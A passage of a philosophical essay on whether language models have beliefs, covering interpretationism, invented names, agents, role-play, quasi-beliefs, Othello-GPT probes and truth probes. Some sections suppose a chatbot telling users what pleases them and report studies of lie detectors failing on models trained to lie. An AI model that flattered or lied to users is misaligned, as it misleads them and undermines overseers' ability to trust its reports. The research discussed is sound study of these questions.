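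The same reasoning seems right for belief. We learned the word from human cases, so if human brains turned out not to have a separate state for each belief, it would be more reasonable to conclude that beliefs don't need separate states than that nobody has ever believed that dogs have fur. A tangle of inner states can therefore count against Sally having beliefs only if Mary's brain isn't a tangle too. Anyone who denies that Sally has beliefs for this reason is also predicting that neuroscientists won't find such a tangle in people.

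## The evidence from the behaviour of chatbots and software agents

Sally the robot and Block's lookup machine are imaginary, but people now have long conversations with real machines that don't work from a list of replies and that nobody fully understands. We can predict much of what these machines do by attributing beliefs and desires to them. Whether that is evidence for the attributions depends on what else could produce the same behaviour, so it helps to know how the machines work.

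*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) describes how language models work and how developers turn them into chatbots and agents. A language model works on text divided into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given "The cat sat on the", it turns each token into a long list of numbers and revises the lists over many layers, so that the list for "sat" comes to reflect that the cat did the sitting. It then calculates a probability for every possible next token. A program picks a likely one, such as "mat", adds it to the text and runs the model again. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until the model predicts existing text well. To make a chatbot, developers have people or other AI systems rate the model's replies, then adjust the numbers again to make highly rated replies more likely. To make an agent, they let the model issue commands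 to tools such as code editors and web browsers, and add the results to the text it is continuing.

The first stage of training rewards a model for continuing text plausibly, not for believing what the text says. People with beliefs wrote most of that text, so we should expect a good predictor to write like a believer whether or not it is one. For this reason *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) urges us to look carefully at how these systems work before describing them as we describe people, though it doesn't claim that such descriptions could never be warranted. Fluent conversation is therefore weak evidence of belief on its own. Behaviour that imitation doesn't obviously explain would be better evidence.

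### A name that nobody had used before

The psychologist Alison Gopnik compares language models to libraries and printing presses, which pass on what people have written but have no ideas of their own. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, call this view bibliotechnism and begin by defending it. A photocopied page about Shakespeare refers to Shakespeare because the original did, even if a faulty copier produced it by accident. New sentences are not a serious problem for the view. A crude program that swaps one name for another could turn "Shakespeare was born in 1564" into "Barack Obama was born in 1564". Perhaps nobody has ever had that thought, but the sentence still gets its meaning from the people who supplied its words and structure.

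New names are harder to explain in this way. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, to pick a historical figure, invent an unrelated name for that person and give facts about them without revealing who it was. GPT-4 described "Marion Starlight", who was born in the 18th century, served on the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution, became increasingly paranoid, and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but presumably nobody had ever called him that. In a second task, a model would draw a picture out of typed characters, name its parts and use the names to describe it. Those names couldn't get their reference from earlier texts, because the picture didn't exist until the model drew it. Lederman and Mahowald give only one example, from GPT-4, and assume that models could do both tasks reliably.

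A defender of the library view could look for someone else whose intentions gave the name its reference. The people who rated the model's replies are one possibility, but Lederman and Mahowald expect that a model without training on those ratings would do nearly as well. The developers are another. A precise thermometer can display a temperature that nobody has thought of, because its makers intended its numbers to stand for temperatures. But a team might have built the same language model just to measure how probable sentences are. The user could have intended the name to refer to whoever fitted the description, but a random text generator might have produced the same request by chance, and the reply would still seem to be about Robespierre. Lederman and Mahowald find the reader the most promising candidate, though they point out that a reader can make equally good sense of letters that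 the wind has blown in the sand, which mean nothing.

These replies depend on the intuition that the name refers to Robespierre, which a sceptic may not share. *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* argues that models can't plausibly have the intentions that meaningful language requires, although people can still learn things from what they write. But whether or not the name means anything, the sceptic still has to explain the model's behaviour, such as why it would answer "Arras", Robespierre's home town, when asked where Marion Starlight grew up.

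Lederman and Mahowald's explanation, that the model intends "Marion Starlight" to stand for Robespierre, predicts its answers to questions that nobody has asked yet. We could also test it in a way we can't test people, by returning to the same point in the conversation a hundred times and asking who Marion Starlight was. If the model always named Robespierre, that would support the attribution. If it sometimes named Saint-Just, who sat on the same committee and was guillotined on the same day, it might never have settled on anyone and only have been writing a description that fitted both men.

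### What follows for someone unsure about interpretationism

Suppose the model passes such tests. For Lederman and Mahowald, an attribution explains behaviour well if it is sufficiently simpler than its rivals and predicts behaviour accurately enough across a wide enough range of situations. Saying that an apple wants to reach the ground is no simpler than citing gravity, and it predicts less. But explaining why someone bought a coffee by the biology of their cells would be vastly more complicated than saying that they wanted one, and the gain in accuracy would be too small to make up for it. They think that explaining a model's invented names by its intentions is more like explaining the purchase by the person's desire for coffee.

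If interpretationism is true, a good explanation of this kind is direct evidence that the model has beliefs and intentions. Nobody has proved interpretationism, but Lederman and Mahowald argue that anyone who gives it some probability should become more confident that models have beliefs.

The numbers here are invented. Someone gives interpretationism a probability of 0.3. She thinks that if it is true, there is a 0.2 chance that the model has beliefs, and that if it is false, the chance is 0.1. She then learns that attributing beliefs and intentions explains the model's behaviour very well. This raises the first chance to 0.8 but, to be cautious, she leaves the second where it was. She also assumes that what she has learned has no bearing on whether interpretationism is true. Her overall probability that the model has beliefs changes as follows:

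before: 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.13

after: 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31

The usefulness of attributing beliefs and desires to a system can be evidence that it has them, even for someone who thinks interpretationism is probably false. A merely prudential benefit, such as enjoying chatbots more, would not change any of the probabilities.

The argument is weaker for someone who is nearly sure that interpretationism is false. If she gave it a probability of 0.05, her overall probability that the model has the belief would rise only from 0.105 to 0.135. But the model's success may also be evidence of belief under other theories. A representationalist might regard it as a sign that the model has an inner state standing for Robespierre. If that raised the probability of belief, assuming interpretationism is false, from 0.1 to 0.2, the original total of 0.31 would become 0.38.

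Most of the increase comes from the jump from 0.2 to 0.8, which is too large for one invented name to justify. Lederman and Mahowald agree that only careful study of a wide range of behaviour will settle the matter. They also don't consider having beliefs a great achievement, since rabbits, spiders and possibly fish have them.

### Agents that write and repair software

Interpretationists want to see a system act on its beliefs to get what it wants, and writing about Marion Starlight is a rather limited action. Goldstein and Levinstein consider the objection that a language model can't do much because it only produces text. They reply that engineers have connected models to robot arms, and that one such system can pick out a bag of crisps from other objects on a counter when asked. They also point out that much human action now takes place in text. A person who could only type would still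 have beliefs and desires.

Games provide some evidence of planning. In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers to split a sum of money and a receiver accepts or rejects the offer. If the receiver rejects it, both get nothing. Goldstein and Levinstein cite a study by Mei and colleagues (2024) in which an early version of ChatGPT tended to offer more after playing the receiver. The later GPT-4 didn't change its offers, but it demanded less as the receiver after playing the proposer. Goldstein and Levinstein take this kind of adjustment to suggest that models can reason about other players. But the models may instead have been reacting to whatever text came earlier, which Goldstein and Levinstein themselves regard as a reason to doubt that models have goals.

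Coding agents are stronger evidence. Given a description of what a program should do, an agent divides the job into parts, writes code in several files, runs tests, and tries something else when a test fails. It often writes a plan and follows it. An interpretationist will naturally say that it has beliefs about the state of the code, wants to meet the user's specification and intends to carry out its plan. These attributions also fit Bennett's unity condition well. Editing a file, searching the web for an error message and undoing yesterday's change may have nothing in common except that each helps to get the program working.

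We can test an agent for false beliefs much as McGregor and Chrisley's scientist tested the blob. If somebody renames a file after an agent has listed the folder's contents, we would expect the agent to try the old name, get an error and list the folder again. The old name was still in the text the model was continuing, and someone who dislikes talk of beliefs could explain the mistake that way. But that explains how the agent stores the information, just as an account of someone's brain would explain how she remembers where she left her keys. It conflicts with the explanation in terms of belief only if storing information in this way rules out belief.

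Goldstein and Levinstein give three reasons for caution about attributing beliefs and desires to software agents. The agent's goals come from the user's instructions, so attributing desires to it may add nothing beyond those instructions. Each session also starts afresh, so the agent doesn't build up a stable set of beliefs as people do. Finally, they cite an argument by the philosopher Raphaël Millière that training gives models shallow habits rather than an ability to weigh one value against another. On this view, an agent's apparent goals may be a patchwork from its original training, its later training, the developer's standing instructions and the user's request.

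The fact that a goal came from someone else is not a good reason to deny that a system has it. A junior lawyer who gets all her tasks from a partner still wants to finish them. But the origin of a goal does affect what counts as evidence for it. If a user asks an agent to run a test, the agent's running it is no evidence of a desire beyond a tendency to follow instructions. Finding a way round an obstacle that the user didn't foresee is better evidence.

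Short memory is also a fairly weak objection. A man who can't form new memories may still believe it is raining while he looks out of the window. Many developers also now let agents save notes and read them in later sessions. Goldstein and Levinstein discuss a more demanding version of the objection, based on the philosopher Grace Helton's view that a belief must be able to change in response to strong evidence against it. A model's weights, the numbers set by training, stay fixed while people use it. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that a model can still learn from the text it is given. For instance, it often does better at a task after seeing a few examples. They suggest that a model might therefore have beliefs during a conversation, even if what its weights store is too rigid to count as belief.

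The patchwork objection is the most serious of the three because it makes a prediction. If an agent's goals are a patchwork, they should not stay consistent when the situation or the wording changes.

### Answers that change with the wording

Goldstein and Levinstein think instability may be the most serious threat to the view that language models have beliefs and desires. A small change in a question's wording can produce very different behaviour, which makes it hard to see the model as using various means to reach one goal. If a chatbot recommends buying a house when a user asks "Should I buy?" but renting when the same user asks "Should I rent?", we could hardly say it believes buying is better.

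The first of their two replies is that each session produces a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires. An agent playing chess today wants to win and has no interest in the poem that another agent, running on the same model, wrote yesterday. We can explain each agent's behaviour by its own goals.

Treating each session as a separate agent keeps the attributions useful within a session but makes them much less useful across sessions, because what we learn about one agent may not apply to the next. It also risks making the attributions irrefutable. We could make any inconsistent system look consistent by dividing it into enough agents, much as we could explain anything the lectern did by choosing the right beliefs. Sessions are a natural place to draw the line, because the text of one doesn't normally become part of another. But dividing by session doesn't remove the inconsistency if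 the chatbot changes its advice about the house halfway through a conversation merely because the user has rephrased the question.

Their second reply is that the model may have a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, that leads it to say different things to different people. The instability would then be evidence of lying, not of a lack of beliefs. An experimenter could test this by varying the wording of the question independently of what the user seems to want to hear. If the chatbot recommended buying to users who sounded keen and renting to users who sounded nervous, however they phrased the question, the goal of pleasing them would explain its advice. If the advice also changed when the new wording revealed nothing about the user's hopes, that goal would explain much less.

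Even if the chatbot passed this test, we wouldn't know that it was lying. To lie about the house, it would have to believe one thing and say another. It might have no view about houses and simply say whatever would please the user. So on the second reply, we may still be able to attribute to the chatbot a desire to please, and whatever beliefs about the user go with it, but not most of the beliefs it appears to express.

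Goldstein and Levinstein call for more research on how far models' behaviour stays the same under different prompts, especially in games. In a small example of such research, Arghal and colleagues found that rotating or reflecting a grid map did not significantly affect how well the model reached its goal. A model can be stable in navigating a grid but unstable in its opinions about housing. On an interpretationist view, we should then attribute goals to it in navigation but not in housing.

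### Playing a part

Users sometimes change a chatbot's behaviour deliberately. If someone asks a chatbot to play a sea captain who is convinced that the Earth is flat, it will warn the crew about the edge. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) defines a model as believing something if attributing the belief helps to predict its behaviour. Role-play makes this definition hard to apply, because attributing a flat-Earth belief to the chatbot predicts the captain's next line very well but fails as soon as the user asks for help with a geography essay.

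We know how to separate a human actor from his part. The actor playing Macbeth doesn't call the police about the murder, and he runs for the exit if the theatre catches fire. We attribute to him the beliefs that explain what he does on stage and off, including the belief that he is in a play. We can try the same with the chatbot by saying it believes that the Earth is round and that the user wants a story. These two beliefs explain both the captain's warnings and the help with the essay.

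An actor goes home after the performance, but a chatbot may always be playing a part. Developers trained it to produce its usual helpful manner, so that could be one more part. Someone looking for the model's own beliefs could check which attributions hold up across many parts. If a model uses the same correct rules of arithmetic when playing a flat-earther, a pirate and a patient teacher, we have better reason to attribute beliefs about arithmetic to it than to attribute any of the characters' opinions to it. But nothing of interest may stay the same across the parts, in which case only the characters would have anything like beliefs.

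### Attributing beliefs by default

*Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) argues that, despite these difficulties, the burden of proof falls on those who deny that chatbots have beliefs. If we had written to a pen friend for years and found the replies coherent, well informed and responsive, we would conclude that our friend had a mind without ever seeing them in person. The paper argues that we should apply the same standard to a machine, and attribute beliefs to it until we find a good reason not to.

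One reason to doubt that a model has an ability is that it fails at tasks it should be able to do if it had that ability. If a tutor thought a student understood arithmetic, but the student did no better than chance on tests set by anyone else, the tutor would suspect him of cheating or memorising the answers. Similarly, if a model passes one version of the Sally–Anne test but fails when somebody changes an irrelevant detail, we have less reason to think that it understands false beliefs.

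Grzankowski and colleagues accept this kind of argument in principle, but warn that a failure can have other causes. Models were notoriously bad at counting the letter r in "strawberry". They received the word as tokens, perhaps "str", "aw" and "berry", and so had no direct access to its letters, which is more like poor eyesight than poor reasoning. Models have also made mistakes with an old riddle about a surgeon who can't operate on a boy because he is her son. They still answered that the surgeon was the boy's mother in versions where his mother had just died in a car crash. People make similar systematic mistakes. Many will answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although it was Noah who built it, and we don't conclude from this that they have no beliefs about the Bible.

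This is a fair answer to isolated mistakes, but it doesn't fully answer the problem of instability. Most people who say "two" correct themselves when someone points out the error, and their other answers show that they know who built the Ark. We can explain the slip as an exception only because the rest of their behaviour is consistent. If a model gives conflicting answers to most questions on a subject, we can't explain its mistakes in this way.

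The other kind of reason concerns how a model came to behave as it does. A sceptic may say that a model only predicts the next token, so we don't need beliefs to explain its behaviour. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that this explanation counts against attributing beliefs only if it competes with that attribution and is the better of the two. Often they don't compete, just as we can describe a person in terms of neurons without denying that she has beliefs. The next-token explanation also predicts very little, because it fits whatever the model writes. If we say that the model understands false beliefs, we expect it to pass new versions of the false-belief test. The sceptic needs a more specific rival explanation, such as the hypothesis that the model is matching superficial patterns.

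They admit that the sceptic's explanation is sometimes a real alternative. Models learn from text in which people describe their experiences, which may be enough to explain why models describe experiences too. The same seems true of some statements about desires. If a chatbot writes that it would love to see Paris, this is very weak evidence that it would, because a good predictor of human writing would produce such sentences anyway.

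Language models also weaken the argument from the pen friend, which treats convincing letters as evidence of a mind. Before these models existed, only people could keep up such a correspondence, so the letters were excellent evidence. We should now expect a machine trained on vast amounts of human writing to produce convincing letters even if it has no beliefs, assuming such a machine is possible. The letters may still be some evidence, but they deserve less weight than they did when no other explanation was available.

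Grzankowski and colleagues finally defend the cautious claim that people's readiness to attribute beliefs to models gives us a defeasible reason to accept those attributions, provided that belief doesn't require anything as demanding as conscious experience. Their example of an undemanding theory is Fodor's. If a model has inner states that represent things and play the right causal role, they would say it has a lean but genuine kind of belief, even if human belief involves more. This version of the argument starts from behaviour but still depends on what is inside the model.

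### The argument from simple observation

Cappelen and Dever (2025) argue in *Going Whole Hog* that we can tell whether a chatbot has beliefs and desires without examining its internal workings. They start from the observation that chatbots understand and answer our questions, and add that mental abilities come in networks. On their view, anything that reliably gives correct answers on a subject knows about that subject, and anything that knows something also believes it. Answering is also an action, and actions have intentions and goals behind them. They conclude that ChatGPT is a "full-blown" agent with beliefs, desires and plans.

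Cappelen and Dever treat these links as evidence. They don't claim that behaving in a certain way is all there is to having beliefs, so they aren't interpretationists, and they can accept that Block's lookup machine has none. If we find Jones holding a knife over a corpse, we reasonably conclude that he is the murderer, although he could conceivably be innocent. Similarly, they say, the mere possibility of a machine that talks without thinking doesn't weaken the evidence that chatbots think.

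A sceptic will reject the observation itself and deny that chatbots understand anything. Cappelen and Dever reply that people are extremely good at detecting minds, and they put the success rate at well over 99 per cent. We hardly ever attribute beliefs to a refrigerator or fail to attribute them to a person. The best-known apparent exception is ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that followed simple rules. But they cite a company vice-president who talked to ELIZA without knowing what it was and wrote "this is ridiculous" after four of its sentences. People have spent far longer talking to modern chatbots and still describe them as understanding.

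However, this success rate comes from a world in which nearly everything that could hold a conversation was a person, so it doesn't show that we can tell systems with minds from those without. Cappelen and Dever acknowledge that we may be detecting people rather than minds, but they answer that we don't seem to rely on bodily appearance, since we readily attribute thoughts to fictional creatures that look nothing like us. Our willingness to attribute thoughts to these creatures doesn't show that we would be accurate about a machine that had learned to write from our own books.

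They also argue that people mean these descriptions literally. If someone says her refrigerator is angry and a friend asks whether refrigerators can get angry, she will admit she only meant that the ice machine is broken. If she says ChatGPT told her how to get from Heathrow to central London and the friend asks whether it really tells her things, she will insist that it does and describe the instructions it gave. This is good evidence that she isn't joking or exaggerating, but not that she is attributing beliefs. A traveller who says the departures board told her to go to platform 4 would also stand by it, since "told" can just mean "gave me the information", and she doesn't think the board believes anything.

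Cappelen and Dever have a better argument, which starts from the reliability of a chatbot's answers. If Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, correctly names the capital of Spain and we deny that it knows the answer, its success looks like a fluke, and we have no reason to trust it about the capital of Peru. Its reliability does need explaining, but knowledge isn't the only possible explanation. A pocket calculator is reliably right about sums, and even McCarthy, who attributed beliefs to thermostats, didn't attribute them to calculators. The case for chatbots' beliefs therefore depends on the many things they do that calculators don't, such as drawing new conclusions from what a user has just told them. We can accept that evidence without claiming that we simply see their understanding.

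### The charge that interpretationism finds too many believers

DeVita, in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, argues that interpretationism attributes mental states to artificial systems too freely. Grzankowski and colleagues mention the same danger. If belief requires only making simple assertions or choosing actions to suit the circumstances, even a chess computer or a chatbot with a few stock phrases might qualify. A very detailed account, however, is too restrictive. People tend to feel uncomfortable when evidence contradicts their beliefs, for example, but a definition of belief that required this discomfort might exclude a creature that reasoned perfectly well without it.

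An interpretationist can avoid counting some simple programs as believers by requiring that attributed beliefs and desires predict a wide range of behaviour. ELIZA is easier to predict from its short list of rules than from any beliefs, and attributing beliefs to it would lead to wrong predictions within a few exchanges. The chess computer is harder to exclude, because "it wants to win" predicts its moves very well, though only at chess. Dennett would accept it as an intentional system with few beliefs on few subjects. Someone who is certain that no chess computer has ever believed anything should take this result as evidence against interpretationism.

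That would also weaken Lederman and Mahowald's argument. If the person in the earlier calculation lowered her probability for interpretationism from 0.3 to 0.1 after thinking about chess computers, the success of the attributions would take her from 0.11 to only 0.17. How much we can learn about chatbots from their behaviour therefore depends partly on whether we are willing to attribute beliefs and desires to much simpler machines.

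### Quasi-beliefs

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers proposes a way to discuss what chatbots do without first deciding whether they have beliefs. He says a system has a quasi-belief if an appropriate interpretation of its behaviour would treat it as having that belief, and he defines quasi-desires in the same way. Interpretationists define belief itself in exactly this way, but Chalmers uses the definition only to introduce a new term. For example, someone can say that a chatbot has a quasi-belief that its user is a beginner and a quasi-desire to be helpful, and predict from this that it will avoid jargon. This leaves open whether the chatbot really believes or wants anything.

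The standard for having a quasi-belief is deliberately low. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, a blog post about the paper, quotes Chalmers as calling quasi-beliefs "cheap" and using a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, as an example. DeVita's complaint therefore doesn't apply to them, since there is no need to object to the claim that a vacuum cleaner has quasi-beliefs about the furniture. But attributions of quasi-beliefs can still be wrong. If a chatbot's advice on whether to buy a house changes every time the question is reworded, it has no quasi-belief about whether to buy. Chalmers accepts that inconsistency can rule out quasi-beliefs on some subjects, but thinks that current models are consistent enough to have a great many on others.

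He also suggests that we talk to a virtual entity tied to the memory of a particular conversation, rather than to the abstract model or the hardware running it. This is close to Goldstein and Levinstein's suggestion that each session is a separate agent, and it has the same drawback, because the quasi-beliefs of one such entity may tell us little about the next.

Congdon objects that we still have to settle whether these systems really believe anything. That is true, and Chalmers doesn't claim otherwise. The term "quasi-belief" lets us set that question aside, which is useful for a programmer who only wants to know which file an agent will open next. But it can mislead people into thinking that a system with quasi-beliefs has no real beliefs, which the definition doesn't imply.

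The conclusion to draw from a quasi-belief depends on one's theory of belief. An interpretationist can call it a belief, because on that view any system that meets the definition of a quasi-belief has the belief. A hard instrumentalist can say that people, like machines, have only quasi-beliefs. For a representationalist, a quasi-belief is a reason to look for an inner state that would make it a real belief. Language models are unusually easy to search for such states because researchers can record and alter every number inside them.

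## The evidence from inside language models

We can find out which of two events a person thinks is more likely by letting her pick one and promising her a dollar if it happens. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that this won't work on a language model, which can't collect the dollar and might not care about it. But researchers can read every number a model calculates, change some of them, and rerun the same conversation from the same starting point to see what difference the change makes, none of which they can do with a person.

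Representationalists can therefore search a model for the kind of state they think belief requires, and interpretationists can check how far their predictions are likely to hold in new situations.

### Reading a state and changing it

Suppose researchers want to know whether a model encodes that a word is plural. They feed it thousands of sentences and record the list of numbers it produces at one layer for a word in each sentence. They label each list "singular" or "plural", then adjust a small classifier, called a probe, until it predicts the labels well from the lists alone. They then test the probe on lists from new sentences. If it still predicts well, the lists contain information about whether the word is plural.

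A probe's success doesn't show that the model uses the information. A list of numbers that only preserved the words of a sentence would also contain it, and a powerful probe could compute the answer from those words. Researchers therefore train the same kind of probe on a network whose connections have random strengths. If the probe does almost as well there, its success on the trained network is weak evidence of what that network has learned.

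Changing the state is a stronger test. In Goldstein and Levinstein's example, a model given the text "I ate these" should assign a higher probability to "apples" than to "apple" as the next word. Without changing the text, researchers can alter the numbers for "these" so that they represent a singular word, then let the calculation continue. If "apple" becomes the more likely word, the model was using the state. If nothing changes, the probe had found information that the model did not use.

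An intervention changes a state inside the model without changing the text that normally produces it, so researchers can see whether the output follows the state or the text. The magnetic field in McGregor and Chrisley's experiment likewise separates two things that normally go together.

### A network that learned Othello from lists of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. When a new disc and another of the same colour enclose a line of the opponent's discs, the enclosed discs change colour. A move can therefore affect squares some distance away, so anyone given only a list of moves has to work out what the board looks like.

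Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model to predict the next move in 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Its vocabulary was 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc. The training data included neither the rules nor a description of the board. After training, the model's top prediction was illegal just 0.01% of the time. A second model, trained without games that began with one of the four possible opening moves, predicted an illegal move just 0.02% of the time when tested on games with any opening, so it can't simply have memorised its training games.

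This still left open whether the model tracked the board or relied only on correlations between moves. Li and colleagues trained probes to read from the model's activations whether each square was black, white or empty. The best probe was wrong about 1.7% of the time, compared with 26.2% for a similar probe on a network with random weights.

They then changed what the model represented by adjusting its internal numbers partway through a calculation until the probe classified, for example, a white disc as black. They repeated the adjustment at each later layer, because the model otherwise partly restored the true colour from information they hadn't altered. If the model was using this representation, it should now predict the moves that are legal on the altered board. Over 1,000 positions, it made an average of 0.12 errors, counting both illegal moves it predicted and legal ones it missed.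 Judged against the same altered boards, its original predictions averaged 2.68 errors. On another 1,000 boards, which no legal game could produce, the intervention reduced the average from 2.59 errors to 0.06.

Correlations between moves are a poor explanation for the model's behaviour on the impossible boards, because no game in the training data could have led to those boards. The model's ordinary behaviour could not have provided this evidence, because in a real game the moves always determine the board. If the model has beliefs at all, Li and colleagues had in effect given it a false one about a single square.

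Altering one square at a time also showed which squares a prediction depended on. For the model trained on random games, these were mainly the squares that made the move legal. The predictions of another model, trained on championship games, also depended on many other squares, as we would expect if it was predicting good moves and not just legal ones.

Later researchers have revised the account of how the model works. Li and colleagues had needed fairly complex probes, because simple linear ones, which only add up weighted numbers, were wrong at least 20% of the time. *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* reports that linear probes work when the discs are labelled as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, instead of as black or white. These labels suit the model's task better than colours do, because it has to predict both players' moves.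 *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) contrasts the model, which was not trained to win, with AlphaZero, a program that learned to play strategic moves to win.

*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a 2024 interim report, found evidence that the model works out the state of the board using many independent rules, each covering a small part of it. The evidence didn't rule out that the model had also learned a single compact method. *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* found mild evidence against the idea that individual neurons carry out readable rules, though it tested only a very specific set of rules.

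Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that a patchwork of rules may make the model's behaviour less psychological. This seems a weak reason to deny that the model represents the board. Its predictions depend on the state that the probes detect, however it arrives at that state, and Bennett's unity condition supports an attribution most strongly when many separate mechanisms produce a single pattern.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, extended this result beyond one small network by training seven language models on the game, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They found that the models recovered the layout of the board with up to 99% accuracy and learned very similar features of it. This is good evidence that training a model to predict sequences can make it represent the situation that produced them. But an internal state that represents a black disc is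 not yet a belief, and researchers have also looked for a state that marks whole sentences as true.

### Early probes for truth

If a model had an internal state that tracked truth, we could compare it with what the model wrote and catch it lying. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes on thousands of statements labelled true or false, such as "The hyena has a freshwater habitat". They trained each probe on five subjects and tested it on a sixth, to check that it had found truth in general and not something specific to animals or cities. The probes' accuracy on the sixth subject was impressive.

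Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, repeated the experiment on Meta's LLaMA 30b. After training on other subjects, their probes judged 81% to 83% of statements about science correctly. When the statements were negated, as in "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to between 37% and 41%, which is worse than random guessing, although about half the statements were true. When they also trained probes on the original science statements and on negated statements about companies, accuracy rose only to between 53% and 60%. The probes had apparently learned to detect something that correlates with truth in affirmative sentences but not in negated ones.

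Burns and colleagues had tried to do without labels. They trained a probe on pairs such as "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat", without telling it which was true. If p and q are the numbers that the probe gives to a sentence and its negation, training makes this total as small as possible:

(1 − p − q)² + (the smaller of p and q)²

The first term is small if the two numbers add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. The second is small if one of them is close to 0. The method was often more than 80% accurate, and slightly more accurate than the models' own answers. But a probe can make both terms small without detecting truth. If it gives 0.97 to every sentence without a "not" and 0.03 to every sentence with one, the total is only 0.0009. When Levinstein and Herrmann tried the method on simple sentences, their probe at one layer gave an average of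 0.968 to affirmative sentences and 0.035 to negated ones, and it was right 55% of the time.

More training data could fix the problem with negation, but Levinstein and Herrmann think other properties will be harder to rule out. Researchers can only label sentences when they know whether they are true, and nearly all the true ones are also widely believed, easy to check online and acceptable to scientists. A probe could detect any of these properties instead of truth and pass every test, then give wrong answers on the disputed questions we most wanted it for.

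Even an accurate probe might not reveal what a model believes. Suppose your uncle is always wrong about the stock market. You can make excellent forecasts by predicting the opposite of what he says, but your forecasts aren't his beliefs, because he buys shares based on his own. A probe may similarly turn information in a model into correct answers that the model never uses.

### Four conditions for a belief-like state

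In their later paper, Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions for a state to count as belief-like. A state can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree.

Accuracy requires the state to be correct on most questions where we would expect the model to have true beliefs, such as the capital of France, but not necessarily on monetary policy. True beliefs should help explain why the model does so well.

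Coherence requires the readings to be consistent with one another. If the state marks "Paris is in France" as true, it should mark "Paris is not in France" as false, and rewording a sentence without changing its meaning shouldn't change how it is marked. The same method of reading should also work for combined sentences, such as "Paris is in France and Proust was French".

Uniformity requires the same method to work across subjects. A probe fails this condition if it reads truth from one pattern for sentences about numbers but needs a different pattern for sentences about cities.

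Use requires the model to rely on the state as it would on a belief when it generates text. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine shifting a model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood. If the model recommended an umbrella for a walk in the rain before the shift and recommends a newspaper after it, that is evidence of use.

Herrmann and Levinstein choose these conditions on practical as well as evidential grounds. They want a state that can "fruitfully play the role of belief", and whether a state can do so depends partly on how useful it is to the people studying the model. They prefer accuracy to reasonableness partly because reasonableness is harder to test, and they call uniformity a pragmatic requirement. If a model tracked the truth in a different way for each subject, they would grant that it had beliefs in some sense, but not that it had a single belief-like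 representation.

Researchers have a practical reason to look elsewhere when a state is hard to read, but that difficulty isn't evidence that the state isn't a belief. Uniformity across subjects does provide some evidence, though, because a property that merely coincides with truth in sentences about cities probably won't match it in other subjects. A state that tracks truth in every subject is therefore more likely to represent truth itself.

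### Which conditions models have met since

Models have come closest to meeting the conditions of accuracy and coherence. *Truth is Universal* (2024) presents a classifier, designed to handle negation, that separates simple true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy. Friedman and Duede (2026) report in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that this research found that models represent truth along two directions instead of one. A direction is a way for the model's numbers to vary together. One direction separates true statements from false ones in general, and the other depends on whether the statement contains a negation.

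An example with invented numbers shows how this could have caused the early probes' errors. Suppose that a true statement scores 1 on the general direction and a false one scores −1. On the other direction they score 2 and −2, but negation reverses these scores. A probe trained only on affirmative sentences can separate true from false by adding the two scores, which gives 3 for true sentences and −3 for false ones. But a true negated sentence gets 1 − 2 = −1, so the probe classifies it as false. The probe does worse than chance on negated sentences, as most of Levinstein and Herrmann's probes did. A probe that used only the general direction would classify them all correctly.

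The evidence on uniformity is mixed. Friedman and Duede report that Marks and Tegmark found a clear linear structure for truth in large enough models, and that it carried over from one set of statements to another. But two studies from 2026 found that probes often fail when a model has a reason to produce false statements. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight probes on 8,916 answers from three models playing characters with false beliefs, such as conspiracy theorists. Many of the probes failed, particularly at telling a character's correct answers from its incorrect ones, as a probe would if it had learned only to detect role-play.

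*Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested four lie detectors. When 31 models lied because a prompt had given them a reason to, all four detectors worked better on more capable models. But on 13 models that had learned to lie through training, the detectors that relied on internal activity or on the probabilities of words did much worse. The only detector that still worked well was a model that read the liars' written reasoning. Its accuracy was 82%, with lies and honest answers weighted equally, partly because Cooney had chosen liars whose reasoning showed their beliefs. Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what models believe.

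Use is the condition with the least evidence. Marks and Tegmark altered the states that seemed to represent truth, and this changed whether models called a statement true or false, which is a limited kind of use. It would be more like belief if altering the same states also changed a model's advice, plans and answers to related questions, as in the umbrella example. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that this is hard to test, because what a model does with a belief also depends on its goals. True beliefs would be as useful to a model with the goal of deceiving its user as to an honest one.

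### Five conditions on representing anything at all

Goldstein and Levinstein ask a less demanding question, whether language models represent the world at all. They take five conditions from different philosophical theories of representation and argue that models satisfy all of them.

The Othello experiments support the first two, that a state carries information about the world and that it helps to cause behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein also cite more recent research that traces whole chains of states. Researchers found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, had active states for possible rhyming words before it began the line that would end with one of them. They also found that much the same states stood for a concept in English, French and Chinese text.

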